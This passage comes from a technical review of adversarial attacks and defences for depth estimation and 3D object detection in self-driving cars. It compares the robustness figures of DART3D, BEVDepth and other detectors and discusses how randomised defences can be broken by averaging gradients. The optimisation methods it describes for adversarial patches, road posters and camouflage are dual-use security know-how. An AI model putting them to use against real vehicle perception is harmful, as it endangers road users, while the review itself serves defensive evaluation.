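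The network trained contrastively on L0 perturbations did worse than the undefended network under PGD at all three budgets and under the patch attack. This contradicts the papers' statement that every hardened network beat the original against every attack. The training also raised the depth error on clean images by more than a metre.

Reconstruction training reduced accuracy on clean images much less, raising the mean absolute error by 1.6% and the root mean square error by 4.1%. The root mean square error gives large errors more weight, so the network probably got worse mainly where it was already far off. Supervised training left the root mean square error almost unchanged, at 4.648 m.

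DepthHints, a related network, lost more clean accuracy with the reconstruction method. Its mean absolute error rose by 5%, from 2.021 to 2.123 m, while supervised training on L0 perturbations slightly reduced it, to 2.015 m. Under the 1/10 attack, the error fell from 3.19 m to 0.27 m with reconstruction training and to 0.48 m with supervised training. For this network, supervised training may be the better compromise if clean accuracy matters most.

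Training Monodepth2 adversarially from the start took about 70 hours and made it more robust than fine-tuning did, but the clean error rose to 2.468 m, 16% above the original. The method also worked on Manydepth, a more recent network that can use several frames, where training reduced the error caused by the 1/10 attack from 2.68 m to 0.30 m.

### Less protection on unfamiliar cars

The 0.25 m figure comes from attacks on the same photograph of a black BMW that Cheng and colleagues had pasted into the training images. They also attacked four objects that the network had not seen in training:

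| Object | Undefended | Hardened | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black BMW SUV (used in training) | 6.08 m | 0.25 m | 96% |
| Blue Toyota sedan | 4.26 m | 0.65 m | 85% |
| Grey Volvo SUV | 6.38 m | 1.57 m | 75% |
| White Subaru sedan | 4.26 m | 1.41 m | 67% |
| Traffic barrier | 4.48 m | 1.62 m | 64% |

The defence still removes most of the error, but the remainder is 2.6 to 6.5 times as large as on the familiar car. That difference can determine whether a detection counts as correct, because a typical car seen from behind can be misplaced by only about 0.7 m in depth and still meet KITTI's overlap threshold. A shift of 0.25 m is within that limit, 0.65 m is barely within it, and 1.4 m exceeds it. These figures include only the error added by the attack, so the network's ordinary error is additional.

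Pasting a car into the training images contributed much of the gain. When Cheng and colleagues perturbed ordinary street images without adding an object, the trained network's error under the 1/10 attack was 0.82 m. This is within the range for unfamiliar objects, so some of the benefit of pasting probably comes from the network having seen that particular car. Training on many different cars would be an obvious remedy.

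The L0 attack may also have been weaker than it could have been. Cheng and colleagues built adversarial cars on one network and tested them on another. Cars built on the supervised network moved the hardened network's depth estimate by 0.29 m, while the attack that used the hardened network's own gradients moved it by 0.25 m. An attacker with full access could use the transferred car, so the direct attack should never do worse. The gap is small, but a better optimiser might find larger errors.

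The same caution applies to AutoPGD, which is usually stronger than PGD. At a budget of 0.1, it moved the hardened estimate by 0.93 m, less than plain PGD's 1.53 m. Square Attack queries the network instead of using gradients, so it could reveal an obstructed gradient. However, after 5,000 queries it had moved even the undefended estimate by only 0.92 m, and the hardened one by 0.42 m.

For the physical test, Cheng and colleagues fixed a printed patch to the rear of a real car and filmed it on the road. The patch made part of the car appear far away in the original network's depth map, but not in the hardened network's. They show this in images and a video but give no error in metres. The patch came from an attack they published in 2022, and a later attack has proved considerably stronger.

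### A stronger patch leaves an effect

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, optimise a patch's pattern, position and outline together. Earlier patches mostly disturbed the estimated depth of the area they covered, but this one is designed to change the estimated depth of the whole car. Inside the patch, the loss grows with the square of the distance between the current and desired depth maps. On the rest of the car it grows exponentially, so the optimisation prioritises the parts that the patch does not cover.

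On an undefended Monodepth2, a patch covering 11% of the car's area caused an average depth error of 19.2 m and affected 98% of the car. The 2022 patch caused an error of 7.2 m in the same comparison. The patch's shape made little difference, as quadrilateral, rectangular and circular patches produced errors within 0.1 m of each other. The loss mattered far more, with an error of 7.3 m when it included only the term for the patch area and 17.7 m when it included only the term for the rest of the car.

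Zhao and colleagues then tried the attack on a network hardened by Cheng's method. They report that the attack had less effect than on the original network, but the hardened network made "considerable errors when estimating benign samples". This seems to conflict with the clean error of 2.16 m, barely above the original's, but both results could be true because the two tests differ.

Cheng and colleagues measured clean accuracy over whole KITTI scenes, where any single car takes up a small part of the image, while Zhao and colleagues looked at the depth map of a car pasted into a scene. A network could misjudge such a car's depth badly with little effect on the average over all pixels. Cheng's attack figures would not include this error either, because they are measured from the network's own clean estimate. If a hardened network places a car at 10 m instead of 7 m and an attack moves the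 estimate to 10.25 m, the reported error is 0.25 m.

The evidence from Zhao and colleagues is thin, though. It is a single figure with three depth maps, showing the original network on a clean scene and the hardened network on a clean scene and an attacked one. They give no errors in metres for this test, and they name neither the network nor the version of the training. The version matters because the contrastive ones had a large clean error, over 3.2 m. It is also unclear whether they optimised the patch against the hardened network or reused one made for the original.

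The attacks also differ. Cheng's own digital patch test used a fixed square at the centre of the car, which moved Monodepth2's undefended estimate by 2.7 m. The newer patch is about seven times as damaging by that measure, although the scenes and distances differed. An error of 0.39 m under the weaker patch is therefore a poor guide to the error under the stronger one. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to run the newer attack on each hardened network and measure both estimates against the car's true distance.

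### Better depth supervision without adversarial training

A detector might also become more robust simply by estimating depth more accurately on clean images. BEVDet and BEVDepth allow a fairly direct comparison, because they differ mainly in BEVDepth's LiDAR-supervised depth map. When both used the smaller ResNet-50 backbone, BEVDepth scored an NDS of 0.149 under attack, about 40% higher than BEVDet's 0.107 (Xie et al., 2024).

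The relative gain overstates the benefit, because BEVDepth was also better on clean images (0.406 against 0.377) and the absolute difference under attack is 0.042. With the larger ResNet-101 backbone, that difference shrinks to 0.027, or 21%. BEVDepth has five million more parameters than BEVDet, but size alone cannot explain its lead, since BEVDepth with the small backbone beat BEVDet with the large one.

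The results across attacks do not quite fit the explanation that more accurate depth protected BEVDepth. Its lead should then be largest under attacks on location, but with the small backbone its NDS was 66% higher under the pixel attack on class and 31% higher under the pixel attack on location. LiDAR supervision may have improved the image features in general, or correctly placed features may make an object easier to classify. Xie and colleagues illustrate BEVDepth's better depth with maps from clean images, which cannot show how well the depth held up under attack.

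Detectors that estimate no depth map make the results even harder to interpret. The table compares three of them with BEVDet and BEVDepth, all using a single frame. The last column gives the mAP under pixel attacks that target location.

| Detector | Depth map | Clean NDS | Attacked NDS | Share kept | mAP, location attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet (ResNet-50) | yes | 0.377 | 0.107 | 28% | 0.093 |
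| BEVDepth (ResNet-50) | yes, LiDAR-supervised | 0.406 | 0.149 | 37% | 0.130 |
| PETR (ResNet-50) | no | 0.367 | 0.119 | 33% | 0.079 |
| PETR (VoVNet) | no | 0.455 | 0.153 | 34% | 0.084 |
| BEVFormer-Base | no | 0.413 | 0.159 | 38% | 0.089 |
| DETR3D, balanced training | no | 0.434 | 0.195 | 45% | 0.154 |

DETR3D was the most robust of these detectors, so a detector can withstand attacks relatively well without an explicit depth map. But omitting the map does not guarantee robustness. PETR and BEVFormer also omit it, and they did worse than BEVDepth, which has one, when the attack targeted location. Those are the attacks in which one would expect a corruptible depth map to do the most harm.

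DETR3D's score also depends on its training and on the attack. Training for the version in the table oversampled rare classes, as it did for BEVDet and BEVDepth. Without this oversampling, DETR3D's NDS under attack was 0.176. Under AutoPGD, DETR3D scored an NDS of 0.137, below the monocular detectors FCOS3D (0.156) and PGD-Det (0.170), although all three had an mAP of about 0.05. DETR3D also received larger images than BEVDepth (1600 × 900 pixels against about 704 × 256), which gave an attacker about eight times as many pixels to change.

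### A second study agrees only in part

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird’s-Eye-View Representations*, tested five of the same camera detectors independently. They used four kinds of patch attack, optimising a separate pattern for each object in each image, one pattern for each class, one that stays consistent when two cameras see the same object, and one that stays on the object over time. These are the NDS values with patches at their 5% size setting:

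| Detector | Clean | Per object | Per class | Two cameras | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 0.377 | 0.162 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.206 |
| BEVDet | 0.372 | 0.079 | 0.154 | 0.111 | 0.127 |
| BEVDepth | 0.404 | 0.091 | 0.204 | 0.118 | 0.177 |
| DETR3D | 0.422 | 0.168 | 0.295 | 0.152 | 0.283 |
| BEVFormer | 0.479 | 0.159 | 0.359 | 0.148 | 0.350 |

BEVDepth beat BEVDet in all four tests and at all the other patch sizes that Zhu and colleagues tried, which confirms the direction of Xie's result. But the advantage sometimes reflects only BEVDepth's higher clean score. With per-object patches, BEVDepth kept 23% of its clean score and BEVDet kept 21%. In the two-camera test, which counts only objects that two cameras see, BEVDepth kept a slightly smaller share than BEVDet.

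Detectors without a depth map also do well against patches, and more consistently. DETR3D and BEVFormer had a higher NDS than BEVDepth in every patch test. BEVFormer's good scores against the class-wide and lasting patches are probably partly due to its use of earlier frames, as Zhu and colleagues suggest.

The studies contradict each other on whether FCOS3D, which predicts one depth per object from a single camera, withstands patch attacks better than BEVDepth. In Zhu's tests, FCOS3D scored 0.162 against per-object patches, far above BEVDepth's 0.091 and about the same as DETR3D. In Xie's tests, BEVDepth with the small backbone did better than FCOS3D under both kinds of patch attack, scoring 0.189 to FCOS3D's 0.130 when the patch targeted location.

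The attacks' different goals may explain this. Xie's attacks are designed to change the class or location of predictions that already match a real object. Zhu's attacks raise the detector's whole training loss, which also increases when the detector reports objects that do not exist. Zhu and colleagues found many such false detections when they inspected BEVFormer's map under attack, where empty areas had become active. They conclude that the map has a large amount of unused space that an attacker can corrupt.

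Their evidence for this is suggestive. The same kind of attack changed the image features of DETR3D and BEVFormer by almost the same amount (normalised errors of 4.75 and 4.80), so the difference must arise later in the network. But they measured only these two detectors, neither of which estimates a depth map, and they illustrated the false detections with examples.

The two studies also draw opposite general conclusions about BEV detectors, partly because they classify DETR3D differently. Xie and colleagues count it as a BEV detector because it works with candidate positions in 3D space, while Zhu and colleagues do not because it never builds a complete top-down map. DETR3D's robustness therefore counts in favour of BEV detectors in one study and against them in the other.

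Both studies support only a narrow claim about depth awareness, that a detector relying on a depth map is more robust when LiDAR supervision has made its depth estimates more accurate. BEVDepth learned depth from clean images only, and its protection is correspondingly weak. In Zhu's tests with per-object patches at the 10% setting, its NDS fell to 0.073, while FCOS3D, which has no LiDAR-supervised depth map, still scored 0.118.

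## Whether the robustness exceeds standard training and carries over to other attacks

The main evidence that DART3D beats standard adversarial training comes from two tables in the 2023 preprint. One compares it with four existing monocular detectors that Li and colleagues trained on IDP. The other compares it with its own detector without the denoiser and the random switch. DART3D is ahead in both, but its lead in moderate AP under IDP is 2.0 points over the best of the four detectors and 4.1 points over the stripped version.

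### Four rivals trained on IDP

The rivals are GUPNet, MonoDLE, MonoDDE and *DID-M3D*. Li and colleagues trained them on IDP examples, then attacked them and DART3D with the same four attacks. These are the 2023 results for moderate cars on KITTI, in AP (R40):

| Attack | GUPNet | MonoDLE | MonoDDE | DID-M3D | DART3D | Lead over best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10.48 | 8.59 | 10.16 | 9.43 | 12.36 | 1.88 |
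| PGD | 8.21 | 8.02 | 8.86 | 6.24 | 9.27 | 0.41 |
| MI-FGSM | 8.28 | 8.45 | 6.74 | 6.74 | 9.73 | 1.28 |
| IDP | 4.93 | 4.76 | 5.16 | 5.97 | 8.00 | 2.03 |

DART3D also leads under all four attacks on easy cars, by 1.5 to 2.9 points, and on hard cars, by 0.9 to 1.4. The best rival is a different detector in every row, so the last column is a harder test than a comparison with any single rival. DART3D averages 9.84 over the four attacks, and the next best detector, GUPNet, averages 7.98.

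Standard adversarial training accounts for most of this robustness. Without it, GUPNet scored 2.23 under PGD and 1.04 under IDP. Adversarial training on IDP raised these scores by 6.0 and 3.9 points, and DART3D scored another 1.1 and 3.1 points higher.

GUPNet is also the closest match for DART3D, which copies its backbone and head layout. DART3D leads it by 1.3 points on clean images, 1.9 under FGSM, 1.1 under PGD, 1.4 under MI-FGSM and 3.1 under IDP. The lead grows clearly only under IDP, the attack that both detectors trained on. Under the other three, it is about what one would expect from DART3D's higher clean accuracy alone.

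Yet a lead on clean images often disappears under attack. When both are adversarially trained, GUPNet beats MonoDLE by 3.5 points on clean images but by only 0.2 under PGD, and MonoDLE is slightly ahead under MI-FGSM. DART3D keeps its lead, which is therefore modest evidence of extra robustness to attacks it was not trained on.

Li and colleagues report that DART3D improves on *DID-M3D* under IDP by 40% on easy cars, 34% on moderate cars and 144% on hard ones. The last figure is so large because *DID-M3D* has the lowest hard score of the four rivals, at 2.55. DART3D's score of 6.21 on hard cars is 18% higher than MonoDLE's 5.27.

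### Points kept and share kept

Dividing each score by the same detector's clean score gives a less favourable picture of DART3D:

| Attack | GUPNet | MonoDLE | MonoDDE | DID-M3D | DART3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 77% | 85% | 76% | 72% | 83% |
| PGD | 60% | 80% | 66% | 47% | 62% |
| MI-FGSM | 61% | 84% | 50% | 51% | 65% |
| IDP | 36% | 47% | 38% | 45% | 54% |

MonoDLE keeps the largest share of its accuracy under FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, while DART3D keeps the largest share only under IDP. PGD lowers MonoDLE's accuracy by 2.0 points, from 10.1 to 8.1, and DART3D's by 5.6 points, from 14.9 to 9.3. DART3D is still 1.2 points more accurate under PGD because it was more accurate before the attack.

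The two measures probably diverge because the detectors get different cars right. A weak detector correctly locates mainly near, plainly visible cars, and its predicted boxes for these can shift a little and still meet the overlap threshold. A better detector also locates some distant cars, but their boxes barely meet the threshold, so a small depth error is enough to make them fail.

Suppose that eight cars in a scene are so easy to detect that no attack within the budget can shift their predicted positions far enough to make the detections incorrect. A weak detector correctly places these eight and two borderline cars, but loses the two under attack. A strong detector correctly places the same eight and seven borderline cars, but loses six under attack. The weak detector keeps 80% of its correct detections and the strong one 60%, although the strong one still places nine cars correctly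 and the weak one eight.

For a vehicle under attack, the number of correctly placed cars matters more than the share kept, so the comparison in points is more relevant. But that comparison favours DART3D because it is more accurate to begin with, while the share counts against it because of the borderline cars it adds. Isolating the effect of the defence would require two detectors with equal clean scores. DART3D is ahead on both measures only under IDP, so that result depends least on the choice of measure.

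### An ablation with a weak control

Li and colleagues tested the two additions separately, but only under IDP. In AP (R40), the results were:

| Version of DART3D | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 6.11 | 3.88 | 3.02 |
| Denoiser only | 6.46 | 4.00 | 3.16 |
| Random switching only | 7.00 | 3.94 | 3.35 |
| Both | 10.56 | 8.00 | 6.21 |

On moderate cars, the denoiser alone adds 0.12 points and random switching alone adds 0.06, but together they add 4.12, about 23 times the sum of the separate gains. Two parts can depend on each other, but it is hard to see what "random switching only" means here, because the random number in DART3D's training algorithm only decides whether an image passes through the denoiser. Without a denoiser, the detector trains on the perturbed image whatever the number is.

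On this reading, the third row is a second run of the control, and the two rows differ only by chance. They differ by 0.89 points on easy cars, 0.06 on moderate ones and 0.33 on hard ones. The denoiser's separate gains on easy and hard cars (0.34 and 0.14) are smaller than the chance differences for the same categories, so they would not be evidence that it helps on its own. The gain from using both is far larger and would still need an explanation.

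Alternatively, Li and colleagues may have kept the denoising network in the third row and removed only the residual loss, training the network on the detection losses alone. The row would then be a real experiment, showing that a network applied at random does little unless it has learned to denoise. They do not say which version they ran.

The control itself scored surprisingly low. Its 3.88 on moderate cars is below all four rivals, which scored between 4.76 and 5.97 after training on the same attack. It should be close to GUPNet's 4.93, given how much of GUPNet's design it shares. The improvement that the abstract of the preprint advertises is the gain over this control, and it shrinks when the comparison is with an existing detector:

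| DART3D's gain under IDP over | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own detector with neither addition | 4.45 | 4.12 | 3.20 |
| GUPNet | 3.63 | 3.06 | 3.02 |
| The best rival at each level | 2.91 | 2.03 | 0.94 |

In principle, the first row is the better experiment, because it compares versions of one detector, while the rivals differ from DART3D in other ways too. But Li and colleagues give no clean scores for the stripped versions, so we can't tell whether the control was easy to attack or was already a poor detector, for example because it had less training or tuning. If it was a poor detector, 4.12 overstates what the two additions contribute. A gain of two to four points under IDP is a fair reading of both tables. For the other attacks, the only comparison is with the rivals.

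### How much could be chance

The preprint's abstract also gives the gains over the control as 4.415, 4.112 and 3.195 points, but the ablation scores imply 4.451 and 4.122 for the first two. These look like copying errors and don't affect the conclusions. The inconsistencies in the bird's-eye-view scores are more concerning. On hard cars under IDP, the full method scores 9.11 in the ablation but 9.99 in the comparison of denoisers, and the mismatch on easy cars mentioned earlier is larger.

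Some of the rival methods' scores also look odd. MonoDDE and DID-M3D have the same score on moderate cars under MI-FGSM (6.735), although their easy and hard scores differ. DID-M3D under PGD and MonoDLE under IDP both score higher on hard cars than on moderate ones, which is unusual on KITTI.

Without repeated runs, we cannot tell how much the scores would change if the models were trained again. The lead of 0.41 points under PGD is smaller than several of the discrepancies above and is too small to establish that DART3D is better under that attack. The lead of 2.03 under IDP is more convincing. DART3D leads in all twelve comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than twelve independent results would be, because all twelve of its scores apparently come from one trained model. If that model happened to turn out well, it would do better in every comparison.

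### Four attacks of one family

FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM and IDP all use the sign of the loss gradient to change the image, and all limit how much each pixel value can change. They differ in the number of steps, the use of momentum and the choice of loss at each step. Another chart in the preprint adds BIM and I-FGSM, which are two names for the same attack, FGSM repeated in small steps.

Good results on all four therefore show that DART3D did not merely learn to resist one search procedure, which is how Kurakin and colleagues' one-step training failed in 2016. However, DART3D had the easier task, because one would expect training on a strong attack to help against weaker attacks of the same type. IDP is the strongest of the four attacks even against detectors trained on it, leaving the four rivals an average of 5.2 points, while PGD leaves them 7.8.

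Li and colleagues also trained DART3D on each of the four attacks in turn and tested each version on clean images and under the various attacks. They present the results in a chart and say in the text only that training on IDP can improve both 3D and bird's-eye-view detection. They trained all four competing methods on IDP, so the main comparison has no detector trained on PGD with the summed loss, which is the more usual form of adversarial training. The comparison shows what DART3D adds to training on IDP, but not whether an ordinary GUPNet would have done as well trained on PGD as on IDP.

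### What makes an attack different

An attack poses a new problem for a defence when it lets the attacker make different kinds of changes. For example, the depth estimators trained on PGD in 2023 still made large errors when the attacker could change a third of a car's pixels by any amount.

The attacker may also want a different error. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that hide a real object from attacks that make the detector report an object that does not exist. Hiding a vehicle can cause a collision, while a false detection can make the car brake or swerve unnecessarily. A detector trained to keep its detections of real cars in place under attack may still be prone to false detections, since these can arise where there is no car.

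Attacks can also exploit the earlier frames that some detectors combine with the current one. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) inserts a traffic cone into nuScenes scenes and changes its colours so that detectors overlook it. The attack keeps the cone at one place in the world and renders it in earlier frames as well as the current one. For BEVFormer, passing the gradient back through the detector's memory of those earlier frames hid the cone better than ignoring that path. The attack limits how far each colour value may move, much as PGD does, so the type of limit alone does not identify the kind of attack. A defence that relies on earlier frames, as RESBev does, would need to be tested against this kind of attack.

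Finally, a detector trained on one adversarial pattern may have learned to cope with only that pattern, and not with others of the same kind. To find out, the tester has to optimise a new pattern against the trained weights. PGD does this automatically because it computes a new perturbation for every image, but patches, camouflage and adversarial objects take hours to optimise, and testers often reuse the ones they have. Three recent studies of BEV detectors have tested adversarial training against such physical attacks, and in all of them it matters whether the attack was reused or optimised again.

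### PGD training against an adversarial object

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, designed a cylinder that disrupts the detection of nearby vehicles without touching them. It has a radius of 0.3 m and a height of 2 m, and is placed 0.1 m from a rear corner of the vehicle. They optimised its colours and, slightly, its shape to lower the detector's confidence in the vehicle, shift the predicted box and disturb the top-down feature map. The same object had to work across the whole dataset. As a control, they placed a plain grey cylinder at the same spot, since any object there can block the view.

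They then replaced 10% of BEVDet's training data with PGD examples, made in 20 steps with a budget of 8 grey levels, and fine-tuned the detector for two epochs. The table gives the NDS of the standard and fine-tuned detectors. The success rate is the share of vehicles detected beside the grey cylinder that the detector misses beside the adversarial one. A detection needs an overlap of at least 0.3.

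| BEVDet | Other objects can hide the cylinder | Grey cylinder | Adversarial cylinder | Drop | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | 0.358 | 0.210 | 41% | 61% |
| PGD fine-tuned | no | 0.342 | 0.234 | 32% | 51% |
| Standard | yes | 0.368 | 0.267 | 28% | 45% |
| PGD fine-tuned | yes | 0.352 | 0.279 | 21% | 35% |

The fine-tuned detector still loses a fifth to a third of its score, and Li, Xiang and colleagues conclude that their attack gets past simple defences. The table also shows that fine-tuning reduces the drop in NDS by about a quarter in both settings.

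Even this benefit may not be due to robustness. They optimised the cylinder on the standard BEVDet and reused it on the fine-tuned one, and adversarial objects usually work less well on weights they weren't optimised for. In their own transfer tests, the BEVDet cylinder lowered the NDS of BEVDet4D, a version that uses several frames, by 0.093, while a cylinder optimised on BEVDet4D itself lowered it by 0.140. Switching models therefore reduced the damage by a third without any defence, slightly more than PGD fine-tuning did. The fine-tuned BEVDet is presumably more similar to the original than BEVDet4D is, so part of its gain may still be real.

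Testing with a newly optimised cylinder would have answered the question. Optimising the original took 14 hours on eight GPUs, so a second was feasible. A new cylinder would probably have done more damage than the reused one, so the scores above are a best case for the defence.

The defence was also light, since only a tenth of the training data was adversarial and the description suggests that the examples were prepared in advance. Standard adversarial training recomputes them at every update. Li, Xiang and colleagues do not report how the fine-tuned detector performs under PGD, so it may have been vulnerable even to the attack it was trained on. Their result shows that a small amount of PGD training does not stop an adversarial object, but full adversarial training could do better.

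### Training on the camouflage used in the test

Results are much better when training and testing use the same pattern. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, created BEVCA, a camouflage for an Audi E-Tron in the CARLA simulator. They optimised it against BEVFormer-base so that the top-down features around the car resemble those of the same scene without the car. They then fine-tuned several detectors on 500 samples showing the camouflage, taken with camera configurations absent from the test set.

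The table gives car AP for five versions of BEVFormer. The last column is the share of lost accuracy that training restored.

| Version of BEVFormer | Normal paint | Camouflage | Camouflage, after training | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 | 99% |
| Small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 | 44% |
| Tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 | 26% |
| Base, with segmentation | 0.750 | 0.329 | 0.683 | 84% |
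| Small, with segmentation | 0.634 | 0.331 | 0.599 | 88% |

The base model recovered almost completely, but the tiny one regained only a quarter of what it had lost. The versions with segmentation, which also mark the area that vehicles cover, recovered well at both sizes, so model size doesn't fully explain the difference.

Lyu and colleagues do not report testing the trained models against a camouflage newly optimised to fool them. They also give no post-training results for the six other adversarial textures they had used as baselines for the attack. The detectors may therefore have learned that this particular pattern belongs to a car. A striking pattern that always appears on the same model of car could even make that car easier to detect.

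The results for one of their segmentation models, Lift-Splat-Shoot, give some support to this suspicion. Its overlap score was 0.509 on the normally painted car and 0.253 on the camouflaged one. After training, it scored 0.614 on the camouflaged car. A defence that only removed the effect of the attack should not raise the score above 0.509.

Extra training on simulated data could explain part of the increase. The detectors had originally been trained on real driving data, and an earlier round of fine-tuning on 500 simulated samples had doubled BEVFormer-base's score on the normally painted car, from 0.309 to 0.618. Fine-tuning on another 500 samples of normally painted cars would have been a useful control for the adversarial training. Lyu and colleagues also do not report the adversarially trained models' scores on normally painted cars, which would show whether the training had made those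 cars harder to detect.

They also tried simple filters on BEVFormer-base, which may hint at how a denoiser would do against camouflage. Light blurring of the camera images made the attack slightly worse, and the strongest blur raised the camouflaged car's score only from 0.191 to 0.283. JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, lowered it to 0.113 at the strongest setting. Camouflage consists of large coloured areas that survive such filters. DART3D's denoiser is a trained network and could behave differently, but Li and colleagues tested it only on pixel perturbations, not on patches, camouflage or adversarial objects.

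### Fixed and varied posters on the road

In Wang and colleagues' experiments with road posters, the results depend heavily on whether the adversarial pattern varies. Each poster measures 2 by 4 m, lies flat on the road 7 to 10 m from the car, and is meant to make the detector report a vehicle there. They count an attack as successful if the detector predicts an object within 2 m of the poster's centre.

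An earlier attack, AdvPoster, uses one garish pattern for every scene. Wang and colleagues' attack, AdvRoad, generates many different posters that resemble asphalt. A generator network turns a random vector into a poster, and the attack then adjusts that vector to suit the scene. AdvRoad succeeded in 62.6% of attempts against BEVDet and 44.5% against BEVFormer, compared with 91% and 82.6% for AdvPoster.

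Wang and colleagues added the posters to the training data and fine-tuned the detectors for two more epochs. The success rate of AdvPoster, which uses one fixed pattern, fell below 2%, about the rate they measured with no poster. AdvRoad, which uses a varied family of patterns, still succeeded in about 20% of attempts, so the training gave useful but incomplete protection against it. Similarly, in the 2023 work on depth estimation, the hardened network did much better on the car it had trained with than on unfamiliar ones.

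The near-total success against AdvPoster may not hold if an attacker optimises a new poster against the fine-tuned detector, a test Wang and colleagues do not report. They also do not state whether AdvRoad's adjustment to each scene used the fine-tuned detector or the original. If it used the fine-tuned detector, 20% is the success rate of a fresh attack, but if it used the original, the true risk could be higher.

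Another defence leaves the detector unchanged and uses a small network to find the poster in the image and mask it before detection. Masking lowered AdvPoster's success rate against BEVDet from 91% to 19.7% and AdvRoad's from 62.6% to 32.4%, but retraining worked better against both.

Even a poster with no optimised pattern can cause false detections. When Wang and colleagues laid a photograph of a real vehicle on the road, BEVDet reported an object there in 30.4% of attempts, and one version of BEVDet4D did so in 45.1%. Such a poster contains no perturbation for a denoiser to subtract. To resist it, a detector would have to recognise that the pictured vehicle is flat, which again requires judging depth from the image.

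## Whether a randomised defence holds when the attacker knows it

A denoiser that switches on and off at random can cause gradient masking, which can make PGD fail even though a damaging perturbation exists within the budget. The detector then looks robust in the test but remains vulnerable to anyone who can obtain a better gradient.

### Why a failed attack proves little

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from papers accepted at ICLR that year, all claimed to be robust against an attacker who knows the model. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

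They found three causes of masking. Some defences include an operation without a usable derivative, such as rounding pixel values. Others chain so many computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes too large to use. Randomised defences behave differently on every run, so a gradient from one run can point in the wrong direction for the next.

One randomised defence resized and padded each image by random amounts. Its developers tested it against an attack on a small set of fixed sizes and positions, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on the full range as computationally impossible. When Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws from the full range, accuracy fell to zero.

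Testing improved after that, but not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the newer defences they studied, though almost all had already been tested with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Sometimes the original attack had stopped too early. One defence, a group of classifiers trained to disagree with one another, had kept 48% accuracy against ten-step attacks. A step three times as large cut this to 26%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times per image lowered accuracy to 7%, and adding a different kind of attack reduced it to zero. In object detection, the RobustDet defence similarly collapsed when Li, Chen and Hu changed only the step size.

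Among the thirteen, the closest precedent for DART3D is ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. An adversarially trained version kept 50% accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack that used one random draw per step. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 draws at each step, accuracy fell to 32%. The same network with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%, so the random pre-processing made it less robust. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training was too weak to find the worst perturbations for the combined system.

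Later work has found the same weakness in other randomised defences. BaRT, which applies a series of random transformations to each image, was claimed to have 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that the test behind this figure used approximate gradients, and that BaRT did much worse against an attack with exact ones. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) still lists an attacker's ability to average over the randomness as a known limit of such defences.

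### An attacker who plans for both states

DART3D's training algorithm runs the denoiser on a random half or so of the images. If the detector does the same in use, an attacker cannot predict the draw but can plan for both outcomes. A valid test must therefore measure accuracy against perturbations that raise the average loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{on}(x+\delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{off}(x+\delta)$$

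Here $\mathcal{L}_{on}$ is the detector's loss with the denoiser running and $\mathcal{L}_{off}$ its loss without it. Suppose that a detection fails once the estimated depth shifts by more than 0.7 m, about KITTI's tolerance for a car seen from behind. Three perturbations within the same budget might have these effects:

| Perturbation tuned to | Shift, denoiser off | Shift, denoiser on | Average shift | Detection fails |
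|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser off | 2.0 m | 0.2 m | 1.10 m | half the time |
| Denoiser on | 0.3 m | 1.8 m | 1.05 m | half the time |
| Average of both | 1.2 m | 1.1 m | 1.15 m | every time |

A perturbation tuned to one state fails when the detector is in the other. A perturbation tuned to the average of the two causes a smaller shift than each of the others does in its own state, but the shift is large enough for the attack to work in both. A test limited to the first two rows would make random switching appear to save half of the detections.

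The average can also mislead, because a perturbation that shifts the depth by 3.0 m in one state and 0.2 m in the other averages 1.6 m but fails half the time. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), which studies classifiers picked at random for each input, warns that an unsuitable attack can miss a perturbation that works and so overstate robustness. The final score must therefore count how often detections fail over the random draws.

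Most randomised defences have too many states to list, so testers have to sample them. *Stochastic Security* (2020) reports that testers typically average 10 to 30 draws, and argues that a fair test needs enough draws for a stable average. DART3D has only two states, so a tester can compute the exact average with about twice the computation of an ordinary attack.

A test should also cover the two fixed states, with the denoiser always on and always off. Suppose the strongest attack on each state leaves 50% of the cars correctly placed with the denoiser on and 30% with it off. Switching at random with even odds then guarantees only 40%, which is worse than leaving the denoiser on. The actual figure could be higher if the two states need different perturbations, but this has to be tested. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that defences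 often stay robust without their randomness, and recommends testing a deterministic version of each.

The same paper found that randomness can help an attacker who tries repeatedly. If a perturbation hides a car in half of all frames, independently from one frame to the next, it has a 99.9% chance of hiding the car in at least one of ten frames but only a 0.1% chance of hiding it in all ten. Random switching therefore helps little if one missed frame can cause harm, but it helps considerably if the vehicle's software can bridge short gaps in detection.

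### What DART3D's attacker knows

Li and colleagues compared four scenarios, which differ in whether the detector uses the denoiser and whether the attacker takes it into account:

| Scenario | Denoiser | Attacker assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Origin Trained | none | none |
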